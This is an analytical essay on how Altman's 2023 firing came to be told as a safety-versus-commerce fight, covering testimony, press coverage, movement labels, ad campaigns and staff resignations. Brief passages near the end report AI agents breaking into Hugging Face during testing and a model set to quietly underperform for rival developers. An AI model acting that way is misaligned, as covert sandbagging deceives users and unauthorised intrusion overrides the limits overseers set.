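The staff letter appeared on Monday. Mowshowitz at first counted 505 signatures out of 770 employees. More than 700 people eventually signed, according to a guest post in VentureBeat. The signers threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board reinstated him and Brockman. Murati's name came first, Lightcap's second and Sutskever's twelfth.

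The signatories cited OpenAI's safety work as one of the things the board had put at risk, and did not argue for faster releases or against caution. They questioned the board's competence and evidence, saying it had never backed its allegations in writing, had negotiated in bad faith, and had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Jan Leike, who with Sutskever led the team working on how to control future, smarter AI, also called on the directors to resign. Both leaders of that work had turned against the board within three days of the firing, which counts against describing it as a move by the safety side.

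Toner's remark about destroying the company strengthened the two-camp story because it made the directors sound as if they would rather have no OpenAI than one that moved fast. According to Sutskever's later account, executives had told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against the mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would not go against the mission. She was disputing an argument for bringing Altman back, and nobody has produced evidence that the board set out to close the company.

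Money gave people another reason to sign. OpenAI was weeks away from a share sale that valued it at $86 billion, and employees stood to lose a great deal if it fell through. One admitted to Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but pointed to the millions of dollars that staff could lose, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*. A former employee called the threat "sort of a bluff". Some staff did not want to work for Microsoft and were relieved that they didn't have to. A commenter on LessWrong's *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, guessing from outside the company, suggested that each signature also encouraged others, because it made a collapse more likely and left the shares of anyone who held out worth less.

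Sutskever and Murati both signed even though they had complained to the board about Altman. They have since testified that they did so because they feared for the company's survival. Their testimony and a few anonymous remarks can't show why 700 people signed, but they do show that people could sign without favoring commerce over safety.

### From silence to explanation

Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati as a source. Much of their evidence had come from her, and she was running the company for them. They apparently didn't explain this even to Murati, who pressed them for a fuller justification. Reporters had to work from an announcement that suggested serious misconduct and a memo in which Lightcap denied it.

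Only the four directors knew first-hand why they had voted as they did. Lightcap's memo described senior executives as "completely surprised", and researchers told the Post that they'd had no idea it was coming. Someone could therefore know about years of tension over products and still not know what had decided the vote. The Post didn't say how many people it relied on for its main claim or whether any of them was a director. Bloomberg similarly reported that the board and Altman had disagreed over commercialization, safety and speed. Silicon UK's *Shear Takes Over As OpenAI Interim Chief, Promises Independent Probe* traced that report to a single unnamed source. Anonymous sources are often the only way to report on a private company. These sources probably knew that people disagreed, but that wasn't enough to show that the disagreement had caused the firing.

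Sutskever's words at the staff meeting made that step easy. A director who talks about duty to a mission of benefiting humanity may mean that the chief executive is reckless, or that he misleads the board. Some employees thought Sutskever meant that Altman was reckless, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*.

The background also fitted the idea of a conflict between commerce and safety. Less than two weeks before the firing, Altman had announced an app store for custom chatbots. Sutskever worried publicly about superhuman AI. The Post noted that Toner and McCauley worked at think tanks funded partly by Open Philanthropy, and that Toner held Karnofsky's former board seat. It also noted that the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found a company "more focused on safety". These facts were accurate, but they showed only what some directors probably believed about AI, which is weaker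 evidence of why they fired Altman than a record of their discussions would be. The Post also grouped D'Angelo with the people worried about existential risk, although the only evidence it gave was a remark that OpenAI should not become just another giant corporation.

After that, repetition made the theory look better supported than it was. The VentureBeat post, written by an executive at the public relations firm Edelman, cited "various reports" of a conflict between Altman's money-making and the board's caution, and cast Altman as the protagonist and Sutskever as the antagonist. Readers who saw the explanation in five places might reasonably have thought five newsrooms had confirmed it, when several were citing one another or the same few people.

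The official denials didn't stop it, because nobody offered an alternative with any detail. The Daily Beast's opinion piece shows how this worked. Its author noted that an OpenAI executive had ruled out malfeasance, concluded that the charge about candour was a pretext, and decided that the real cause must be an ideology that feared superintelligent AI. In the same sentence of the same memo, Lightcap had ruled out safety as well. Mowshowitz, who was trying to stick to established facts, wrote on Monday that "we do know" the board thought Altman was moving too quickly, without enough concern for safety. He also warned that this was not a pure story of doomers against accelerationists. (The accelerationists of the e/acc movement had no one on the board.)

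Some journalists criticized the coverage or the board's part in it at the time. Platformer listed the official explanations and found that they all but exonerated Altman. It argued that the directors' silence had made him the "protagonist and hero", helped by well-judged posts from him and his allies. It also complained that social media had turned the debate into "warring fandoms". The Columbia Journalism Review set out several competing theories on 30 November, including Q* and Altman's quarrel with Toner. But it also called that quarrel a microcosm of two schools of thought about AI, and concluded that those who wanted to accelerate research had won. The board's defeat could support that conclusion only if the board had been trying to slow AI down.

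Mowshowitz later thought that Altman's allies had spread the safety explanation on purpose. In *OpenAI #12* (2025) he called it a false narrative that used effective altruism's bad reputation against anyone worried about AI. There is some evidence for this, since Vinod Khosla, an early investor, publicly blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". But Lightcap, whose name came second on the letter for Altman's return, had denied the safety explanation on the first Saturday, which would be odd in a coordinated campaign. Sutskever's speech about the mission had also encouraged the explanation before Altman's allies had much time to organize. It could have spread without anyone planning it, because it let investors blame ideologues and let people worried about AI believe that someone had tried to act.

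### The denials and the WilmerHale review

Lightcap's denial is weaker evidence than its wording suggests. He wrote that he could "say definitively" what the reasons were not, but two days later he signed a letter complaining that the board had refused to supply the facts behind its allegations. He also had customers and employees to reassure. Shear is a better witness because he says he asked the directors. He also favoured slowing AI down and put the chance of disaster from it at between 5% and 50%, so he had no obvious reason to hide a safety motive from people who shared his fears. But his phrase "any specific disagreement on safety" does not rule out a general one, and in the next sentence he assured readers that the board supported commercializing OpenAI's models.

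Toner has explained the firing fairly consistently. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust, not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). On X she wrote that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" and had acted to preserve their ability to supervise the company. She would not describe particular incidents.

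She did so in a May 2024 podcast interview, summarized in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). She said that Altman had withheld information for years and had in some cases resorted to "outright lying to the board", and that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. After she co-published a paper in October 2023 that treated Anthropic's approach to safety more favourably than OpenAI's, she said, Altman lied to other directors to try to get her removed. The directors were already discussing whether to fire him by then.

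OpenAI and Toner disagree about almost everything else, but their accounts of the board's motive match. In December 2023, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the old board fired Altman because of a "breakdown in trust" with him, not because of worries about product safety, security, "the pace of development", the company's finances or what it had told investors and customers. WilmerHale also found that the board had acted in haste, without giving Altman a chance to respond.

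Both sides could cite the summary of WilmerHale's findings. The firm concluded that the announcement of 17 November had described the board's reasons accurately, so the directors fired Altman because they thought he had not been candid. This finding doesn't settle whether they were right. The firm also said that the board had acted within its powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The new board declared full confidence in him.

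Toner and McCauley then wrote in The Economist that they stood by the dismissal and that no AI company could govern itself reliably under "the pressure of profit incentives". Taylor's board replied in the same magazine that it had found Altman "highly forthcoming" over six months of almost daily contact, and cited the review's finding about the pace of development. Kachwala began a Reuters report on the exchange, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, by saying that the former directors had blamed concerns over AI safety for the firing, an explanation Toner had denied half a year earlier. But the report quoted them only on independent oversight and the company's public-interest mission.

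### What Sutskever and Murati complained about

Hagey's March 2025 Wall Street Journal article, taken from her book on Altman, supplied most of the missing incidents. Murati had brought the board a list of complaints about how Altman ran the company. Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of what he considered lying and manipulation by Altman. Mowshowitz's summary of the article includes complaints about safety reviews, money and office politics.

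Readers of Hagey's article disagreed about what it showed. Mowshowitz thought it proved that the firing had nothing to do with existential risk or "the safety people". The Decoder wrote in *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts* that it added weight to reports that safety was central. Al-Sibai singled out power struggles in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. They may have disagreed partly because Hagey opened with a dinner at which the investor Peter Thiel warned Altman that believers in AI doom had converted half his staff. This scene leads readers to expect an ideological coup, but the rest of the article doesn't describe one.

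Sutskever confirmed much of this under oath on 1 October 2025, in a deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. His 52-page memo to the independent directors began with the charge that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying", weakened his executives and set them against each other, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Sutskever thought the directors should fire Altman. He said he had been considering it for at least a year, and had waited until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Directors' departures had produced that majority, which helps to explain the timing without any new alarm about AI.

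The deposition also showed that parts of the case were weak. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had accepted her account of several incidents without speaking to the other people involved. Asked why he hadn't checked one claim, he said it "didn't occur" to him. He called the process rushed and the board inexperienced, and said he had since learned the "critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

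His testimony also does not place him in a safety camp with Anthropic. One of his complaints was that Altman had failed to reject Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all research and have Brockman fired. He had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish a paper that praised Anthropic, and at one point had supported removing her from the board. He testified that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors, especially Toner, as much more supportive. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner says that she did not arrange the call with Anthropic and that he is wrong about the other directors' support.

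If Sutskever is right about the merger talks, they are the best evidence of a link between the firing and Anthropic. But the talks began after the vote and ended quickly because of practical obstacles that Anthropic raised. A board that had just fired its chief executive and might lose its staff would have had reasons to consider a merger regardless of its views on safety.

Musk's lawsuit reached a jury in Oakland in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) said Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, but his lawyers used the events of 2023 to argue that Altman was dishonest. "If you cannot trust him, if you don’t believe him, they cannot win," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*.

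Toner testified by video that Altman was fired over a pattern of behaviour involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, and that there was "no one single cause". Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported her testimony and Altman's denial in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Murati described Altman as "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She had still wanted him to stay because she thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart".

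The main complaints vary a good deal in how closely they concern safety:

| Complaint about Altman | Who supports it | Connection with safety |
|---|---|---|
| He said a joint safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved one | Toner, in Hagey's article | Direct |
| He let Microsoft test GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval, and didn't tell the directors | Hagey's article | Direct |
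| He told Murati that the lawyers had cleared GPT-4 Turbo to skip the safety board | Murati's testimony; the head lawyer, in Hagey's article, denied having said so | Direct |
| He didn't tell the directors about ChatGPT before its launch | Toner; Shivon Zilis, a former director | Partial |
| He told Sutskever, falsely, that McCauley wanted Toner off the board | Hagey's article | Indirect, since the quarrel began with Toner's paper |
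| He didn't disclose that he owned OpenAI's investment fund | Hagey's article; Altman called the arrangement temporary and for tax reasons | None |
| He promised both Sutskever and another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, control of research | Hagey's article; Sutskever testified to "conflicting" statements | None |

Few of these witnesses are neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI. Sutskever still has a financial interest in OpenAI, which he thinks is probably paying his lawyers. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. But the witnesses had different interests and still gave similar accounts of Altman's conduct, which makes those accounts somewhat more credible.

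### When the alleged lies are about safety

Three of the complaints in the table are about safety reviews, which counts against the claim that the firing was "not about safety". A review board can stop a dangerous release only if it sees the release first. If a chief executive says that a model has passed when it hasn't, or that lawyers have excused it, the check has failed even if the model turns out to be harmless. The argument is stronger at OpenAI than at most companies because the directors' legal duty was to the mission. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz, who write that some directors took the memos to mean that Altman's job "entrusted him with the future of humanity, but he could not be trusted". Amodei had reasoned in much the same way about the Microsoft deal.

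This reply is good, but it supports a narrower claim than the press made. The Post and others described a dispute over speed, in which Altman wanted to sell products and the board wanted to wait. The safety-review complaints are about whether the directors could rely on what Altman told them. If he had released GPT-4 Turbo just as quickly but told everyone plainly that it was skipping the review, then by Toner's account the board might have argued with him but would not have had its main reason for firing him. It would have had the same reason to fire a slow, cautious chief executive who misled the directors about one another.

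The evidence for the most specific of these complaints is also weaker than it looks. Futurism reported Murati's sworn statement that Altman had wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. Sutskever's memo contained the same charge about GPT-4 Turbo, but he had heard it from Murati, so the memo doesn't independently support her account. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had supported or opposed it. The head lawyer's denial, as Hagey reported it, is better support. None of this shows that the model was unsafe or that anyone on the board thought so.

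The WilmerHale summary settles less than OpenAI has claimed. "Product safety" could mean the safety of the models on sale, which would exclude false statements about how the company approved them. OpenAI published neither the firm's full findings nor a list of the allegations the firm examined, so outsiders can't tell whether the investigators regarded the safety-review complaints as matters of trust or rejected them. A committee of the board that replaced the directors under review oversaw the investigation. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said that people inside the company felt that things had been "covered up or deliberately not documented", then immediately discussed the WilmerHale investigation. Asked about the investigation's integrity, Sutskever said he had been too far removed to judge.

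Toner's denials also call for some caution, because by December 2023 investors were using the firing to discredit everyone who worried about AI, which gave her a reason to present it as ordinary governance. But she repeated them in 2024 and at the trial, when admitting that she had wanted to slow OpenAI down would have done her less harm. OpenAI also had no obvious reason to cover for her.

Safety did play a part in the events leading to the firing. Toner's paper about it angered Altman, and some directors saw his attempt to remove her as fresh proof that he lied. Even Mowshowitz, who otherwise firmly rejects the safety explanation, makes an exception for this. The ideological explanation has survived too. By 2025, Fortune was reporting that executives' doubts about Altman had come to light since the first reports about safety. But Hao's book of that year, according to Big Think's summary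 of its opening chapter, still attributes the firing to an ideological rift over whether OpenAI should take private capital. People at OpenAI certainly disagreed about that, but the four directors have consistently put honesty and oversight first when explaining their reasons.

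## How forums, companies and departing staff spread the labels

The words for the two camps already existed when reporters tried to explain Altman's firing. People on social media, who mostly didn't know what was happening in the labs, had coined most of the terms as jokes or insults. Over the next three years, Anthropic and OpenAI built advertising around a similar contrast, and employees who resigned described it from the inside. The companies and former employees knew what was happening in the labs, but they had their own reasons for describing it as they did.

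### "Doomer", "decel" and "e/acc"

"Doomer" is older than the dispute over AI. In the 2000s it meant someone who expected oil to run short and industrial civilization to collapse. Around 2018, users of the message board 4chan gave the name to a cartoon of a hopeless young man with a cigarette. People who use it about AI may mean someone who is sure that AI will kill everyone, or someone who puts the chance at one in twenty and wants more testing. Those two would disagree about a good deal, including whether to work at an AI company. Because the word also describes a mood, people can use it to dismiss a view without refuting it.

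"E/acc" dates from 2022, when a few pseudonymous Twitter users started the movement. The name combines effective altruism with accelerationism, an older body of thought that favours speeding up capitalism and technology, whatever they disrupt. The best-known founder called himself Beff Jezos. In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had left Google and founded a company to build AI hardware. Supporters added "e/acc" to their names in their profiles, which took little effort and made the movement easy to see. Andreessen did so, as did Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator. Supporters call an opponent a "decel", which is short for decelerationist and rhymes with "incel". Hardly anyone has used the word to describe themselves.

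People reacted to the labels in different ways. Many AI safety researchers rejected "doomer" as an insult. Some writers half-jokingly called their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism", because companies had begun to use "AI safety" for things like keeping a chatbot polite. Shear, who ran OpenAI for 72 hours, called himself a doomer but favoured acceleration on nearly everything except AI, so on most other questions he would have sided with the people who used the word against him. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "d/acc" in November 2023, with the "d" standing mainly for defence. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people and be more careful with the rest. Altman, who had signed the statement on extinction, once joked to Beff Jezos that nobody could out-accelerate him.

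### Andreessen's list of enemies

Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023, a month before the board fired Altman. Most of it celebrates markets, energy and growth. A section called "The Enemy" lists terms that he said were part of a campaign to demoralize society. The list begins with "existential risk" and also includes "sustainability", "social responsibility", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He wrote that the enemies were bad ideas, not bad people.

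Few people who use these phrases would consider one another allies. Trust and safety is the industry's name for the departments that remove fraud and abuse from websites. Many tech ethics researchers think talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. They end up in one camp only because Andreessen saw each of them as an obstacle. A reader who learned the two-camp story from the manifesto would have learned its opponent's version of the safety side.

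Andreessen argued in the manifesto that any slowing of AI would lead to deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented were a form of murder. If AI will cure diseases, people will die of those diseases during each year of delay. This is a serious point, and most people who worry about extinction accept that delay does harm. They disagree with him about whether going faster raises the risk of a catastrophe, which would kill far more people. In the manifesto, he mostly assumes that it doesn't.

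Andreessen believed in the conclusion, but he also had a financial interest in it because his firm invests in AI start-ups. He made an online joke respectable. He listed Beff Jezos among his "patron saints", along with Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, and newspapers that would hesitate to base an article on an anonymous account could quote one of Silicon Valley's most famous investors instead.

### What the forums said about the companies

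Many people who fear a catastrophe from AI argue with each other on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Outsiders tend to treat both as the home of the safety camp. Some users support Anthropic, as outsiders might expect, but others have been among its harshest critics.

Anthropic published its views on safety in March 2023. In the comments on the EA Forum's copy, *Anthropic core views on AI safety*, one reader asked why the company was releasing Claude to the public at all, since this would only intensify the race between labs. If the reason was to pay for safety research, the reader wrote, Anthropic should say so. Another commenter doubted that it needed the money. A third recalled that Claude had a limited release about two months after Anthropic's biggest funder, Bankman-Fried's exchange FTX,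 went bankrupt, and about a month before Google invested. The commenter gave these dates from memory, and they don't establish a motive. Still, people who shared Anthropic's fears were already discussing it as a business that might need customers.

A later LessWrong post, *Anthropic has solved alignment*, sums up the "standard doomer critique" of Anthropic as the claim that its people are "e/acc with better PR". This critique puts the company at the centre of the safety camp in the commercial camp instead. The post defends Anthropic, arguing that each of its moves can be explained by self-interest and also serves its mission. That may be true of any particular move, but readers can't use a defence that covers every possible move to judge whether the company is careful or greedy.

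Forum writers gain readers, and standing among people who might hire or fund them. Forums and the press also use each other's material. *OpenAI exodus*, from May 2024, listed safety staff who had left OpenAI in the previous six months, along with their public posts, which gave any reporter who read it a ready-made pattern. That October, a journalist's article on the departure of Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, appeared on the EA Forum as *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*. Brundage had explained that he wanted more independence and freedom to publish, and that OpenAI had offered to support his work. The journalist saw little sign of hostility, but suspected that the timing was related to OpenAI's plans to become a for-profit company, and took the exit as a sign that the old OpenAI was dead. The suspicion may be right, but Brundage's statement, as quoted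 in the article, doesn't support it.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's executives call their strategy a "race to the top". The idea is that if a company shows it can take precautions and still lead the market, customers, recruits and regulators will come to prefer it, and its rivals will copy the precautions to avoid losing them. Amodei told The Economist in 2025 that other companies feel compelled to follow Anthropic's example. The same article quoted a leaked message to staff in which he explained why he had reluctantly decided to seek money from Gulf states, writing that "No bad person should ever profit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The strategy requires Anthropic to stay near the front of the market, which takes capital, even from sources it is reluctant to accept.

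*Don't rely on a race to the top*, a LessWrong post, accepts that competition between AI companies works for some problems. Customers complain when a model is unreliable, and once one company finds a fix, the others have to catch up quickly. Anthropic often cites its safety framework as another success, but Meta did not publish one until 17 months later, and a single developer that does not join the race can cause the disaster. Customers also notice bad answers more easily than the risk that a lab might lose control of a future model. The post credits Anthropic with never claiming that competition would be enough. It blames some media coverage for implying this, and suggests that Anthropic made the mistake easy by having a catchy phrase for competition but none for regulation.

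Anthropic compared itself with rivals more bluntly in private. According to To Vima, its staff understood the brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative". Amodei likened OpenAI and other rivals to tobacco companies that knowingly sell a harmful product, and compared the lawsuit between Altman and Musk to the fight between Hitler and Stalin. These remarks were meant for colleagues and became public only because people talked to reporters. They are also hard to reconcile with the race to the top, which depends on rivals being decent or at least self-interested enough to follow a good example. If rivals are like tobacco companies, a regulator will have to impose the precautions.

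### The Super Bowl advertisements

Anthropic avoided naming OpenAI in public, but in May 2025 it put up billboards around San Francisco with the slogans "AI that you can trust" and "The one without all the drama". Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, wrote that many people took the second slogan as a reference to Sam Altman's firing in November 2023 and the departures that followed.

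The next campaign was larger. In January 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would put ads in ChatGPT. In February Anthropic released four commercials headed "Deception", "Betrayal", "Treachery" and "Violation", with the tagline "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." Two were to run during the Super Bowl, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In one, a young man asks a muscular trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, asks for personal details, then breaks off to recommend a brand of insoles with a discount code.

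Altman replied in a post on X, which Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026) reprinted. He admitted that he had laughed at the commercials but called them dishonest, because OpenAI's main principle for advertising ruled out what they showed. OpenAI had said that advertisements would be labelled and separate from ChatGPT's answers, and would not influence them. He also wrote that Anthropic "serves an expensive product to rich people", and defended OpenAI's business as a way of giving AI to people who can't pay. He wrote that more Texans used ChatGPT for free than Americans used Claude.

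Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a blog post that accompanied the campaign, responds to the charge of dishonesty. It argues that even a separate advertisement gives a company a reason to keep people talking for longer, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to expand once a company has revenue targets that depend on it. Altman was right about the format OpenAI had announced, and the commercial with the trainer and the insoles was unfair to it. The history of ad-supported websites supports Anthropic's concern about where the format may lead, though nobody can yet say whether ChatGPT will go the same way. The post is also much politer than the commercials. It says Anthropic respects that other AI companies "might reasonably reach different conclusions", which seems inconsistent with the commercials' accusation of betrayal.

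Daniela Amodei said on *Good Morning America* that the campaign wasn't meant to be about any company except Anthropic. Goldman thought it was obviously about another company, and a tagline about advertisements "coming to AI", weeks after OpenAI's announcement, is hard to read any other way.

The two companies were disagreeing about who should pay for a chatbot, not about whether AI might escape human control. "Commercial" had earlier referred to people who wanted to release models quickly, but now it meant a company that sold advertising. Anthropic said in the same post that its own revenue comes from subscriptions and business contracts.

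OpenAI kept the division into two sides but presented its own as the admirable side of builders, not as the commercial side. Altman wrote that OpenAI cared "a great deal" about safe AGI and that "one authoritarian company" would not get the world there. In the same post he accused Anthropic of wanting to control what people do with AI, and he ended by saying that this time belonged to "the builders, not the people who want to control them". Kate Rouch, OpenAI's marketing chief, made the same point: "Real betrayal isn't ads. It's control." During the game, an OpenAI employee contrasted the company's positive outlook with Anthropic's negative one. Brockman reposted this and called it a fundamental difference between the companies' outlooks on AI. The e/acc movement had drawn much the same contrast three years earlier.

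Executives were posting about all of this themselves, so reporters could cover it without leaks or anonymous sources. Before the game, people on X also circulated a made-up Ad Age story about OpenAI's commercial, and Rouch told readers that both the headline and the website were fake. An audience that expected the two companies to be fighting would have found the story plausible.

### Thompson on safety as a commercial advantage

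The technology analyst Ben Thompson thinks Anthropic's warnings are sincere, though cynics call them marketing, and that their sincerity is what makes them so useful to the business. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that labs spend billions on a model, and within months competitors, mostly Chinese, have trained cheaper ones to imitate it. To avoid selling a commodity, a lab needs to deal directly with users and learn from their data. He applies this to Anthropic's release of its model Fable in June 2026, when the company began keeping user data for 30 days, saying it needed the data to catch people who bypass the model's safeguards. Anthropic also announced that Fable would quietly perform worse when someone used it to develop a rival frontier model. Anthropic justified both policies by safety, but they would also suit a company with the economic motive Thompson describes.

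Thompson argues that the justifications work because Anthropic's staff believe them. Researchers can build extremely powerful AI, feel responsible about it and get rich at the same time. He says OpenAI spent the years after ChatGPT in internal conflict because a research lab had accidentally become a consumer company, and that it lost many people to Anthropic. He compares Anthropic with Apple, which presents every self-serving decision as good for users and is often right, but the comparison is no longer reassuring when the product is superintelligence. He fears brilliant people who are sure of their own good intentions more than ordinary greed, and he concludes that Anthropic's leaders effectively want power over everyone.

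In an earlier newsletter, which the programmer Reece (2026) quoted, Thompson described the decision as a hard-nosed move to cut off competitors. Anthropic's employees and supporters saw the same decision as a regrettable safety measure that would keep AGI in responsible hands.

In the technical document it published with Fable, Anthropic said it introduced the restriction because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, though it was unsure how severe the risk was. It expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, it dropped the secrecy and had Fable pass such requests to an older model and tell the user. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have careful companies at the front than to leave the field to others. On that view, a company must succeed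 commercially to do any good, so a policy's profitability doesn't discredit it.

Thompson's examples show that the safer choice is often also the more profitable one for Anthropic. They can't show which consideration decides what Anthropic does. Cases where the two conflict are more useful for that. In one, Anthropic kept Fable's predecessor, Mythos Preview, from the public for two months because of its skill at hacking, a delay that Thompson thinks may have been justified. In another, it refused terms that the Pentagon wanted, and lost the business. Thompson's conclusion about power over everyone goes further than the evidence, since it combines several policies with some predictions about the economy. But he has found a real weakness in the two-camp story, which assumes that sincere concern about safety holds a business back, when at Anthropic it may do more to help.

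### Jan Leike and the promised computing

Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, within days of Sutskever. They had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than humans. Explaining his resignation on X, Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). He added that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point.

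"Shiny products" was an ideal phrase for a headline, and Leike was hard to dismiss as an old enemy because he had signed the letter calling for Altman's return only six months before. His more useful complaint was that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for experiments. When OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, it promised it 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. Lawfare describes this as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, which would be a bigger promise because the total kept growing. Leike gave no figures, and the four years had barely started, so his statement alone can't establish that OpenAI broke its promise. But several people told Fortune soon afterwards that the team had never received anything near the promised share and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

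OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. Altman answered that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Another possible explanation is that its leaders still took the risk seriously in general but gave a product priority each time it needed the same chips. Either explanation would support the two-camp story better than most of the quarrels before 2021, because computing time used for a product can't also go to safety research, and Leike was in a position to know how much his team got.

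He joined Anthropic before the end of the month to do similar work. The move suggests he meant what he said about the research, and also gave him a stake in how people compared the two companies from then on.

### David Robinson's essay

Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and, by his own account, led the writing of the safety reports released with its major products. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years, which he said made him one of the company's longest-serving employees, and explained why in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) includes the longest extracts from his piece.

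Robinson criticized OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. The company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. He argued that this guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His main example was the break-in by OpenAI's own agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

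Some of the departing staffer's criticism fits the commercial label. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". But he also called his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. He faulted the company for lacking expertise and time to think. A lab whose staff all feared extinction could have the same fault, and he addressed his advice to frontier companies in general. He wrote that he might have stayed to fight for changes, but that he and his colleagues were too busy to consider big ones. He thought stronger incentives would have to come from outside the company.

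OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. He listed changes that included tighter security in testing, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. That same week, OpenAI had shelved the launch of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed the company's own safety tests, which supports part of his reply. But the reply doesn't fully answer Robinson, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, and cancelling a launch can't prevent accidents at that stage.

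Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm, and said the decision to speak was his alone. His essay spread quickly. Business Insider reported the news first, TechCrunch quoted the essay at length, and Bot Mutiny quoted TechCrunch. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) described him as part of "a growing chorus" of worried employees, and Constantin, who cited Bloomberg, used the same phrase as a heading. Other employees had also spoken out, including Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic and condemned both.

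### What public resignations can show

A public resignation deserves more weight than an anonymous remark because the speaker gives up a salary and perhaps future jobs, which people rarely do to say something they don't believe. OpenAI staff used to risk even more. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*, revealed that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance there, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, and the company released former staff from the promise. People who speak out now risk less, and some gain attention or a better position at a rival.

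Former employees also know things that outsiders can't, but mostly about their own part of the company. Leike knew what computing his team had asked for, but was less well placed to know why others had refused it. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he suspected other safety researchers had left because they shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, though he acknowledged that he couldn't speak for everyone. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks, which he could speak about from experience.

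The larger difficulty is that people who are content with their employer seldom publish essays about it. Two companies might each have 100 safety researchers, of whom 10 at the first and 60 at the second think their company is reckless. If five people publicly resign from each, readers see the same thing. The resignations show that some well-informed people object, but they are very weak evidence of how many colleagues agree. The engineer chelseavoss did publish a defence of Altman and Brockman while still at OpenAI, but only because the company had nearly collapsed.

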